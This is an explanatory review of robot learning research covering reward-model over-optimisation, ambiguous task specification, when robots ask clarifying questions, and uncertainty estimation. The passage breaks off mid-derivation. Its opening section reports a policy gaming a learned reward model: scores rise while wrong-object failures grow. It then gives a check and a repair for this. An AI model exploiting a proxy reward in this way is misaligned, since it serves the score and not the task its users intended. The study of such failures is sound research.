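When β is small, the highest-scoring attempts dominate, and the result can be much worse. The researchers tested this with a more restricted form of training. The policy turns random numbers into movements, so they froze its network and trained only the choice among 24 fixed sets of random numbers. In one run of 64 test attempts, the average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. This is the usual form of *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while true performance falls.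 Training the same choice on true completion produced 54 successes, so the robot could do the task.

### A prediction made before training

The drawer explanation came after the main Robometer results, so a prediction made in advance would test it better. In a second simulated task, a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The original policy chose between the cubes mainly by position. Stacking the decoy meant not stacking the target, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes.

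Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, even when the decoy was there, as long as the decoy was nearly the same red as the target. The researchers therefore predicted more wrong-object stacks when such a decoy stood in the second position. They tested this arrangement and two others, with three training runs each:

| Target's position | Decoy colour | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Before | After |
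|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the third arrangement, the policy was trained with both decoys and chose much the same position with each. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube, so its scores across both decoys favoured the target's position. Success rose to 88% and 84% in the two arrangements where the policy stopped stacking the wrong object.

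All three predictions were correct, but making them required some knowledge of how the policy chose a cube. In the second arrangement, wrong-object stacks initially scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.34 for all attempts. Anyone relying on those two numbers would have wrongly predicted an increase in wrong-object stacks. The correct comparison was with stacks of the target cube, which scored 0.73.

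### Checking the reward before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that a developer can run before training:

1. Run the original policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

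The last step compares the average score of wrong-object failures with that of all attempts in the drawer task, and with that of stacks of the target in the stacking task. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person could label the videos. When the researchers scored the real arm's original attempts, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and all attempts averaged 0.10, so the check would have given a warning.

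The check was right in all nine sets of simulated training runs, and the researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. But the nine sets cover only two tasks, and several share the same original policy. Each policy was built for a single task, and the drawer policy had about 250 million trainable parameters, far fewer than most VLAs. It is still unknown whether the check works equally well for a large model that can do many tasks. The developer also has to know which wrong objects to look for.

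### Removing the reward for moving the wrong object

If the check rejects a reward, training for less time limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because wrong-object failures rose steadily from the first checkpoint. Another simple fix is to give no reward if any object not named in the instruction moves. This failed on the drawer task because the original policy had also moved another drawer by more than 1 mm in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

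The repair that worked changes the eight images Robometer receives from each attempt. After the attempt, the software uses the simulator's record of the scene at each of those eight moments, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and draws the scene again. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new images show it still closed. On the original policy's attempts, this reduced the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61.

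Training on the repaired reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the problem, wrong-object stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%. The improvement came from resetting the objects, since redrawing the scene without moving anything back did not help.

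This repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't be applied directly to camera images from training on a real robot. It also needs a correct list of the objects that the instruction names. If a user asks for "the mug" and there are two, the software can't determine which one to put back. Some tasks also require moving objects that the instruction leaves out, such as a cup in the way of a cloth. The repair can also hide damage, because it hides changes to unnamed objects. If the robot knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer, the software would stand the glass up again before Robometer scored the scene.

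## Does adding words, pointing or more examples settle what was meant?

If a photo or video leaves the task open, the user can add a sentence, look at the mug they mean, or give another example. The addition settles which task they meant only if it rules out tasks that the photo or video allows. If V is the set of tasks that fit the video and W is the set that fit the words, the robot is left with the tasks in both sets, V ∩ W.

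Suppose a video shows a cup going into a red container at the front left of a table. In the robot's scene the containers have moved, so the cup could belong in the red one, the front one or the left one. Adding the instruction "Put the cup in the red container" settles which one was meant, but "Put the cup in the container" leaves all three possible. Similarly, a second kitchen photo with the kettle in the same spot would have left the kettle's role unclear.

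What an instruction leaves out also gives some information. Someone who asks for the blue mug on the tray and doesn't mention the kettle probably doesn't care where the kettle is. But people also leave out things they take for granted, such as not spilling the coffee, so an omission is weaker evidence than a mention.

### Words and a demonstration together

The container example comes from *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (Yu and Mooney, 2022), in which a simulated arm had to put one of three objects into one of two containers. Yu and Mooney trained policies on 198 such tasks and tested them on 102 others, with a single demonstration of each. A scripted robot produced the demonstrations, and the policy received only their first and last frames.

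In one setting, the instruction specified the whole task, while the demonstration left the container unclear. In the other, the demonstration also left the container unclear, but it was needed to show which of two identical objects to take, because the instruction specified the container but not which object.

| Left unclear | Words only | Demonstration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container, by the demonstration | 17.1% | 20.8% | 25.8% |
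| Container, by the demonstration; object, by the words | 18.4% | 27.5% | 30.5% |

Adding words to the demonstration raised success by 5 points in the first setting and 3 in the second. Yu and Mooney attribute the smaller gain to the instruction, which was complete in the first setting but incomplete in the second. The standard deviations are 2 to 4 points, so the difference between the gains could also be due to chance.

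Ambiguity explains only part of these results. In the first setting the words specified the task completely, yet the policy that received only words did worst. Many test instructions used names, colours or shapes that were absent from training, and the policy often failed to connect them to an object. A second source of information can therefore help when a policy fails to interpret the first, even if the first is clear. Adding the instruction also saved training data, since the demonstration-only policy needed further training on about 50 demonstrations per test task to match the policy that received both.

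Later work found that training a policy on several forms of specification can help even when it is given only one in use. Shah, Martín Martín and Zhu (2023), in *MUTEX*, trained one policy on six forms, including text, speech, goal images and videos. Across 100 simulated tasks, it succeeded 50.1% of the time with a written goal, compared with 41.7% for a policy trained only on written goals. On a real robot, the share of trials in which the robot did the wrong task fell from 35.4% to 16.7%.

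Giving the trained policy several forms together did not raise its success rate, however. It succeeded 61.6% of the time with a goal image alone, 59.2% with the image and text, 63.2% with a video alone and 60.1% with all six forms. Shah and colleagues suspect that the policy had already learned what each form could add. Another likely reason is that the images and videos came from the same workspace as the tests, so they left little ambiguity for a second form to resolve. An instruction helped far more in *FoAM*'s simulated block tasks, where different tasks shared a goal image.

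### Looking at the right object

Pointing suits cases where several objects fit the same description. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze2Act*, let an operator select objects for a humanoid robot by looking at them:

1. The operator wears glasses that track gaze, looks at an object and says a keyword.
2. Software isolates that object in the glasses' image and finds the best match in the robot's camera view.
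3. It draws an outline around the match, and adds a highlight if the operator means a particular part of the object.
4. The policy receives the marked image with a general instruction, such as "hand over the outlined object". The object's position and appearance also go directly to the part of the policy that generates movements.

The researchers compared this with three systems that received text, all built on the same VLA, GR00T N1.5. One used the text directly. The other two, RoboGround and ControlVLA, first turned it into a mask that marks the object. These are the success rates for handing over one of several similar-looking objects, with 50 trials per task:

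| Objects | Text only | RoboGround | ControlVLA | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | 44% | 94% | 62% | 92% |
| Bread | 18% | 32% | 32% | 96% |
| Fruit | 20% | 56% | 44% | 94% |

The text systems received the most specific description available, such as "dark red fruit", which a person could have followed. Much of the gap therefore comes from how poorly these policies connected words to objects after about 50 training demonstrations per group of tasks. On the cups, RoboGround did slightly better than gaze, although the paper describes gaze as better on every object-selection task. A distinctive description can apparently work as well as pointing if the software finds the right object.

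Gaze also helped show the robot where to hold something. When the task was to grasp a hammer by its handle, the robot succeeded in 62% of trials with gaze and 24% with text alone. But a glance at one of two mugs doesn't indicate whether the other would do if the first were dirty. People also look at things they don't want, though the spoken keyword reduces this problem.

### Using words to mark what matters

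A sentence can also tell the robot which parts of a demonstration to ignore. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, did this in three steps:

1. Convert the scene into a list of objects and their colours.
2. Ask a language model, GPT-4, which of these are relevant to the user's instruction.
3. Mark the relevant objects in the image, blank out everything else, and train the policy on the result.

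For "bring me a fruit", the method keeps an orange in the image and removes a drill. In simulated tasks with 10 to 50 demonstrations, policies trained on these filtered images succeeded more often than policies trained on the full image. In a study with 18 participants, choosing the relevant features by hand took much longer than correcting GPT-4's choices, and the resulting policies performed about equally well. The method also worked on a real four-legged robot with one demonstration per task, and most of its failures came from software mislabeling objects.

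The method requires features that are visible and easy to name, and Peng and colleagues note that relative position may be hard to capture. Blanking out is also risky when the language model makes a mistake. If it leaves out the kettle, the policy can't see the kettle and could knock it over.

A gentler approach appears in Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, which learns a reward from demonstrations and language. In their example, a robot arm carries a mug past a laptop and a person. The user demonstrates a curved path and says only "Stay away". A language model compares the path with the shortest route between the same two points and works out that the user probably meant the laptop. A language model then marks each of the 19 numbers that describe the scene as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0), much like the query q in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*. Training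 adds a penalty:

penalty = sum over j of (1 − m_j) × |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

Here r(s) is the learned reward for scene s. Suppose the model has marked the person's position as irrelevant, and randomly changing one of that position's coordinates lowers the reward from 0.7 to 0.5. This adds 0.2 to the penalty. The same drop after a change to the laptop's position adds nothing, because m is 1 for that position. As training reduces the penalty, the reward gradually stops depending on the numbers marked irrelevant.

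In a test with six simple preferences, such as staying close to the table, the clarified instructions included the correct one 76.4% of the time. A reward model given the same language without masks needed up to 4.7 times as much data to match one with masks.

Hwang and colleagues also tested deleting the irrelevant numbers, which is closer to Peng and colleagues' method. Deletion beat the model without masks when the labels were perfect, but it did poorly with labels from a language model, especially as demonstrations were added. Once training has deleted a number, the model can't learn from any demonstration that it mattered. A penalty only makes the reward less likely to depend on that number, so strong evidence from the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong label.

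### Showing the robot what not to do

A negative example can rule out readings that every positive example allows. Suppose the user's photo shows the blue mug on the tray and the kettle by the sink. If the user rejects a second photo that shows the white mug on the tray and the kettle unmoved, "any mug will do" is no longer possible. If the rejected photo instead shows the blue mug on the tray and the kettle on the stove, the kettle's position must matter. Each rejected photo is this informative because it differs from the original in one detail. If both the mug and the kettle had changed, the user's "no" could refer to either.

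*Ergodic imitation* (2021) tested negative examples with 24 participants, who demonstrated how to swing a pole upright on a moving cart. Three good and three bad demonstrations together taught the task better than many good ones. *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) presents a method that learns what to avoid from bad demonstrations alone, for cases where nobody has good ones. Bad demonstrations alone usually leave much of the intended task unspecified, because a robot can avoid every known mistake without doing the task.

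A robot's own failures can also serve as negative examples. Bateman, Tyrrell and Zhu (2026), in *Addressing Ambiguity in Imitation Learning through Product of Experts based Negative Feedback*, studied a robot that learns from people who pass an obstacle on different sides. The robot averages their paths and hits the obstacle. The method works as follows:

1. Learn a probability distribution π over positions along the path from the successful demonstrations.
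2. Generate a path from π.
3. If a person judges it a failure, set aside the parts that many successful demonstrations share, such as the start and the end.
4. Learn a distribution π_fail from the failed path.
5. Replace π with (U − μ × π_fail) × π, rescaled to add up to 1. U has the same value everywhere, and μ is 0 in the shared parts and 1 elsewhere.
6. Generate a new path, and repeat until one succeeds.

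Because the factors are multiplied, one low factor is enough to make a position unlikely. Suppose the probabilities of going left, straight ahead and right are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If a collision reduces the factor for going straight to 0.2 and leaves the others at 1, the products are 0.25, 0.1 and 0.25. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the probability of going straight falls from 50% to 17%.

In simulation, this raised success faster than averaging the distributions or giving failures a negative weight. Success also rose sharply within a few rounds of feedback when a real arm carried a cube past a box. However, the paper gives inconsistent figures for three demonstrations, reporting a rise from 30% to 80% in one passage and from 10% to 100% in another. Each rate comes from only ten runs.

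Only the route is ambiguous here, since everyone agrees that the cube should reach its destination without a collision. The method would be less reliable if the intent itself were unclear, because it assumes that whatever a failure shares with the successes is fine. If every demonstration happened to use the blue mug, the robot would not learn from a failure that the mug was the problem.

### Varying the examples

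Good teaching examples keep the relevant details fixed and vary the rest. If the variation is left to chance, ruling out irrelevant details takes more demonstrations. Suppose a scene has ten irrelevant details, each with two equally likely states. The probability that a given detail stays the same across three demonstrations is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so on average two or three of the ten would still look like requirements. A teacher who deliberately changed all ten in the second demonstration would rule them all out.

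Ordinary users may not teach this way. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that people also vary things they do care about. Someone concentrating on keeping a coffee cup upright may carry it past a laptop at a different distance each time. A robot that treats variation as a sign of indifference would learn to ignore the laptop.

In one study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. They knew that the robot had four aims, which were to keep a mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people. The robot started with data that neglected one of these aims, and each participant added three demonstrations. The researchers then scored how well the robot's choices matched all four aims, from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.018 when participants had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had first watched the robot's current behaviour. It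 rose by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected aim.

Much of that rise came from how the researchers used the new demonstrations, giving more weight to an aim when they knew the person was attending to it. Without this weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the aim. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. But the demonstrations themselves also changed, varying more on the other aims after the robot named one.

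The study suggests that extra demonstrations without guidance may not fill a gap in what the demonstrations convey, even when people know everything the robot should take into account. It did not test whether people deliberately vary irrelevant details. Its participants had moderate experience with robots, so beginners might do worse.

### When words and pictures disagree

A user may ask for the red mug on the shelf but attach a photo of the blue mug there. No task fits both exactly, so the robot has to estimate which source is more likely to be wrong. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) treats demonstrations, steering corrections and speech as noisy evidence of the same intended behaviour. Each has its own loss function, which can reflect the errors typical of that source.

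For the mugs, suppose people name the wrong colour 5% of the time but photograph a stand-in mug 30% of the time, and that the two mistakes are independent. If the user had no prior preference between the mugs, the odds that they want the red one are

(0.95 × 0.3) : (0.05 × 0.7) ≈ 8 : 1

So the robot should follow the words on colour. For distance, the picture may be more reliable. If the user says "about 30 centimetres from the edge" and the photo shows 20, the user may have guessed badly. A rule that always favours the words, or always favours the picture, would therefore be wrong for some features.

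In the systems tested so far, the result seems to depend more on training than on any such reasoning. The CALVIN policy trained on pictures and instructions separately largely ignored the picture, while GIFT's policy performed worse with poor pictures even though the instruction was correct.

Zuo and colleagues tested a related conflict, in which the operator chose a different cup after the robot had started moving. The written instruction stayed the same, and the robot had to follow the operator's new glance. It succeeded in 14 of 30 trials. RoboGround and ControlVLA could update their masks after the change, but they succeeded in only 4 and 5 trials. These results show how hard it is to redirect a movement already under way, but the instruction "hand over the outlined object" fits either cup, so it didn't conflict with the new glance. None of these experiments paired a clear sentence with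 an equally clear picture of a different task, so they don't show how often a robot would follow one over the other.

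## When should a robot ask what was meant, and what should it ask?

When words, pictures and examples disagree or leave the task unclear, the robot can ask the user. But a question takes the user's time, and the answer is useful only if it could change what the robot does.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a user's photos show a red mug on the tray. By the same reasoning as with the earlier photos of the blue mug, the robot assigns probability 2/3 to the user wanting this mug and 1/3 to any mug being fine. The red mug is at the back of a cupboard, so the penalty for fetching it is 1 higher than for another mug. The penalty is 10 for bringing a wrong mug and c for asking.

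| Choice | Cost if the user wants the red mug | Cost if any mug will do | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the red mug | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch another mug | 10 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Ask, then fetch | c + 1 | c | c + 0.67 |

The robot should ask only if c is below 0.33. Otherwise it should just fetch the red mug, which is right either way.

Now suppose the red mug is unavailable, and doing nothing costs 4.

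| Choice | Cost if the user wants the red mug | Cost if any mug will do | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fetch another mug | 10 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Ask, then decide | c + 4 | c | c + 2.67 |

The robot should now ask whenever c is below 1.33. It is as unsure as before, but the answer is worth four times as much because no single action suits both possibilities.

The general rule is to ask when

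(lowest expected cost of acting now) − (average lowest expected cost after hearing the answer) > c

*Value of Information* (2026) proposes this rule for AI agents, and *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide in much the same way. Some robots use a simpler rule based on uncertainty alone. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks when the entropy of its beliefs, −Σ p log p, exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is high just after a question and then falls steadily, which discourages repeated interruptions. But the entropy is about 0.92 bits in both mug examples, so the entropy rule doesn't distinguish between them.

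*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to estimate both sides of the rule. Its system, REVOIR, lists guesses about what the user wants, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of asking. In simulated household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did slightly better than a version that always asked. Language models played the users, so the results may not carry over to people.

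REVOIR also takes later corrections into account. In a question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often found no benefit in asking first. The same reasoning applies to a robot that brings the white mug, because it can swap the mug later, but not to one that puts bleach on a marble table, because it can't undo the damage.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Costs like these are hard to estimate, so a developer can instead choose how often the robot may be wrong and have it ask often enough to stay within that limit. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with KnowNo, a method for robots that receive text instructions. KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that replaces a single guess with a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

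Developers first calibrate the method:

1. Collect N scenarios, each with an instruction and a written description of the scene. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. For each scenario, a language model proposes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
3. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each option is that option's score.
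4. A person who knows the intended task marks the right option. The scenario's error is 1 minus the score of that option.
5. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, and call the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ the threshold q̂. The brackets mean rounding up, and ε is the acceptable failure rate. With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, q̂ is the 341st error.

In use, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂. It acts if one option remains and asks the user to choose if several remain. Suppose q̂ is 0.8 and the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave". If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.3, both are above 0.2, so the robot asks. If they score 0.9 and 0.05, it takes the plastic bowl.

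The method works because the error for a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 errors, so the chance that it is no larger than q̂ is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues made the threshold slightly stricter so that the chosen rate would hold with 99% probability for the particular scenarios they had collected. For tasks with several steps, they used the lowest score that a right option received at any step.

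This approach still works when the model's scores are inaccurate, but the robot asks more questions. In a set of kitchen scenarios, KnowNo reached its target with GPT-3.5, even though that model tended to favour the last two options. It needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when using a Google model.

### What the guarantee leaves out

On a real kitchen robot, with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo reached the right plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% without help. But the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee covers the whole task only if the robot can execute every step.

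The guarantee also fails if the written description leaves out an object, if the user answers wrongly, or if the new home differs from the calibration scenarios. If a robot asks in 67% of cases and users answer wrongly 10% of the time, a guaranteed 85% success rate could fall to about 78%. The rate is also an average, so a robot could meet it by doing very well on clear instructions and much worse on ambiguous ones.

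KnowNo can also ask too much, because it doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. In the first mug example, it could keep both mugs as options and ask, even though fetching the red one is safe and has a penalty of only 1. In 50 trials where a robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes, KnowNo asked for help in 92% and completed 74%.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) address execution in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system samples ten candidate action sequences from a policy, predicts the result of each with a world model, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model scores these descriptions and a "none of the above" option, and the system uses conformal prediction to choose which to keep. If one result remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks which the user wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and learns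 from the correction.

The researchers used 80 calibration examples and 40 test examples, with a target of 85%. For ambiguous instructions such as "move the cup to a bin", choosing among the sampled movements without calibration raised success by 15 percentage points, and asking raised it by about 15 more. Each gain is 3 of 20 trials. In the cup task, people had to intervene in 6% of the robot's time steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in. But each question counted as only one step, which may understate the effort of answering.

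Calibration can't help if the system never considers what the user meant. One test instruction was to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". If all ten sampled movements led to the right-hand hole, the vision-language model tended to approve them without accounting for left-handed users. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list the possible intentions before it scores the movements.

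Letting a model decide for itself when to ask has given mixed results. When Yuan and colleagues told their model to reason step by step, it often asked almost every time, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general reasoning models asked less as they reasoned more. *CLARA* (2026) reports that without specific guidance, vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands.

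### Asking about objects

Before asking about an object, the robot should check whether it could find the answer by looking. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) has the robot gather new views before it asks for clarification. For example, the robot can find a mug hidden behind the kettle by moving its camera, but if it already sees two mugs, it may need to ask which one the user meant.

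*Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (Yang, Lou and Choi, 2022) presents a robot that can ask about an object's colour or location, or point to an object and ask "do you mean this one?" Its planner assigns a reward of 1 to grasping the right object and −1 to grasping a wrong one. Asking about colour or location carries a penalty of 0.1, and pointing carries a penalty of 0.3 because it takes longer. If the robot is right with probability p, the average reward for grasping is 2p − 1. A question about colour or location is therefore worthwhile if it raises p by more than 5 percentage points, and pointing is worthwhile if it raises p by more than 15.

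With 8 to 10 objects on a table and ambiguous requests, the robot retrieved the right object in 64 of 70 trials and asked 2.03 questions on average. Without questions, it succeeded in 32 trials. When it chose its questions at random, it succeeded in 55 but averaged 3.74 questions. Part of the benefit came from correcting recognition errors. In a test on photographs, questions raised accuracy from 86% to 99% even when the description was clear.

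The wording of a question also matters. In a user study, *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) compared specific questions, such as "do you mean this red cup?", with pointing at an object while asking a generic question. The robot identified the intended object after an average of 1.16 questions when they were specific, compared with 1.91 when they were generic. About 79% of people's corrections copied the form of the robot's question, so a good question can also encourage an answer the robot can interpret. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a system that asks about the attribute that would narrow down the objects most. If two attributes tie, it asks about the one people perceive more easily.

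### Holding a dialogue before acting

*Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines asking questions and controlling a robot arm in one system. A vision-language model checks whether the request is ambiguous, asks questions until it can write a clear instruction, and passes that instruction to a network that controls the arm. The vision-language model learned to ask from 1,150 generated dialogues with one to three questions each.

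Lin and colleagues' robot, which had to ask what an ambiguous request meant, succeeded in 82.7% of trials across 11 real tasks, with 20 trials per task. The VLA π0 received the clear instruction from the start and succeeded in 79.1%. Lin and colleagues' system did about as well with the clear instruction as with the dialogue, so having to ask barely affected its success. They did not report π0's success rate on the ambiguous request, so the comparison doesn't measure how much asking helped. The choices were also simple, such as which of three fruits to put on a plate.

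When the researchers trained the vision-language model further on robot movements, it completely lost its ability to hold the dialogue, which is a problem for any VLA that is supposed to ask questions. They avoided this by leaving that model unchanged and training only the parts that control movement.

### Asking whether an outcome counts as success

A robot can show the user a result instead of asking about the request. Singh and colleagues did this to make VICE, which keeps updating a success classifier, practical on a real robot. The user first supplies 80 images of successful outcomes. As the robot practises, it regularly shows the user the recent camera image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success, and the user says whether it is one.

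Choosing the images the classifier was least sure about worked less well. Asking about the highest-scoring image is a better way to find the false positives that the policy would otherwise exploit.

The table shows success rates over ten trials per task:

| Method | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
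| VICE without questions | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions without VICE | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions asked | 25 | 50 | 75 |

The user labelled fewer than one in 200 of the states the robot reached, and training took between 90 minutes and 4 hours. Ten trials are few, but a gap between 0% and 100% is unlikely to be due to chance.

The book task shows why such judgments can express more than a single goal image can. The shelf had several empty slots, and any of them would do. The example images showed books in different slots, and the robot learned to use whichever was convenient from its starting position, usually the nearest. With a single goal image, it would have aimed for the same slot every time.

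### Asking whether a change matters

A yes-or-no answer about a whole scene doesn't show which detail decided it, so Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, ask the user about one detail at a time. In their example, a robot that learned with ceramic and metal mugs fails to fetch a glass one. The user demonstrates the task once, and software edits the scene until the policy's movements match the demonstration, changing as few features as possible. The user sees the edited scene, perhaps with a ceramic mug, and decides whether the difference should matter. If it shouldn't, the software makes copies of the demonstration with different materials and retrains the policy on them.

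In a study with 20 people and 240 responses, participants identified the cause of a failure more accurately when they saw the edited scene. When a feature mattered to the task, they said so 79% of the time. In a pilot, five people who had to pick out the relevant features without such scenes did no better than chance. The method requires a list of features and a way to edit them, and the researchers tested it only in simulated tasks.

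For demonstrated movements, the robot must first work out which feature to ask about. Merker and colleagues' robot names a neglected aim. To identify that aim, they compare how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where a policy pursues or ignores that feature.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has the robot ask for comparisons instead of new demonstrations, which are harder to give. The robot shows the user two movements that differ only in the feature it is uncertain about, says what to look at, and asks which movement is better. In simulations and a user study, choosing better questions and explaining them each helped the robot learn the user's preferences, especially when it could ask only a few.

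### Annoyance and wrong answers

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied when people prefer to answer a robot's questions. In a simulated home, 18 people tidied objects and taught a robot facts such as who owned which mug. They either decided what to teach, answered the robot's questions afterwards, or answered them during the task through smart glasses. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the three methods. The robot's questions made it easier to keep track of what it still needed to know, and answering during the task reduced the need to recall the situation later. Eleven people ranked answering during the task first, but some found the questions disruptive. A robot should probably let its user choose when to answer.

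People may also think better of a robot that asks precise questions. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes experiments in which participants judged a robot smartest when it asked about specific features, such as "Should I keep this orientation at the start?"

Some benchmarks lower a robot's score for asking questions. *PACT* (2026) divides a robot's accuracy by 1 plus the average number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks at every second step scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, and one that is right 70% of the time and never asks scores 0.7. This ranking may be reasonable when mistakes are trivial, but the second robot would still score higher if each mistake broke something.

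Most of these systems assume that users answer correctly. Yang and colleagues' planner assumes that 99% of answers are truthful, and Ren and colleagues assume faithful help. The 79% in Peng and colleagues' study suggests that such assumptions can be optimistic, although its participants judged tasks the researchers had assigned, and people may know their own wishes better.

Even a few wrong answers can make a question pointless. Suppose users answer the mug question wrongly 10% of the time. If the user says any mug will do, there is still an 18% chance that they want the red one, so fetching another mug has an expected loss of 1.8. Fetching the red mug has a loss of only 1, so the robot should fetch it whatever the answer, and the question has no value. When the red mug is unavailable, the question is still useful, but its value falls from 1.33 to 0.8.

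### A possible question for goal images

Singh and colleagues' system is the only one in this section whose tests used goal images as the task specification, and none used demonstration videos. Most received words, and a few learned from demonstrated movements. The following procedure for a goal image is a proposal that combines their methods, and these studies have not tested it:

1. Compare the goal image with the current scene, and list the features that might matter, such as which mug is on the tray and where the kettle stands.
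2. Drop any feature the robot can settle by looking again, and any whose answer would not change what it does. If the kettle is already in its photographed place, for example, there is no need to ask about it.
3. Estimate the value of asking about each remaining feature, allowing for wrong answers. If no value exceeds the cost of a question, act without asking.
4. Otherwise, take the most valuable feature and make a copy of the goal image in which only that feature is different.
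5. Show the two images side by side, name the difference and ask, "Only the mug is different here. Would this also be fine?"
6. Mark the feature as relevant or irrelevant, and return to step 3.

If the user accepts the white mug, the robot can drop the requirement for the original mug; otherwise, it keeps that requirement. Naming the difference should also make users less likely to approve an image because they overlooked the change.

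The edited image has to be accurate, because if the image generator had also moved the kettle, the robot couldn't tell which change the user was rejecting with a "no". A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show that the user would accept the white mug but prefers the blue one, and two pictures can't show a difference in force or in what the kettle contains. For those, the robot would have to ask in words.

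## How can a robot act safely while unsure what was meant?

A robot can't always ask the user what they meant. The user may be out, or the answer may not be worth the trouble of asking. The robot then has to act or hold back while the task is still unclear. It also needs a way to tell that the task is unclear, which the usual measures of a policy's uncertainty often don't provide.

### Movement, scene or task

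A robot reaching for a mug can be unsure how to move, because it could grasp either the handle or the rim. It can be unsure whether the scene is familiar, perhaps because this mug is copper and every mug in its training data was ceramic. It can also be unsure which mug the user meant.

In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) use the standard distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, so relevant demonstrations reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains however much data there is, for example because people do a task in several valid ways. Uncertainty about the task, such as which mug this user wants, needs a different remedy. One word from the user might resolve it, whereas more recordings of people moving mugs wouldn't.

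A goal image might show a white mug on the tray when the kitchen has two white mugs, one of them a guest's. If the person in every training recording took the mug nearest the sink, ten movements sampled from the policy may all go to that mug. The spread among them is then close to zero and the scene is familiar, but if the user is equally likely to want either mug, the policy picks the wrong one half the time. Low spread is therefore not evidence that the policy has identified the intended task. High spread can also mislead, because the ten movements might pass the kettle on different sides and all end at the correct mug.

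### Disagreement, familiarity and spread

A common way to measure a robot policy's uncertainty is to train two or more policies on the same data and compare their predictions, which tend to differ most where the data are sparse. Training and running a second VLA takes a lot of compute, so Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make small random changes to the weights of one VLA and compare the altered copies' predictions. On LIBERO-PRO, which varies the LIBERO simulator tasks, this detected failures better than sampling several actions from the unaltered policy.

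Other methods estimate the disagreement without running the copies, which is easy to get wrong. Many VLAs build up a movement from random noise in T small steps. Suppose a plausible change to the weights shifts each step by about σ/T. If a method treats these shifts as independent, their variances add up to

T × (σ/T)² = σ²/T

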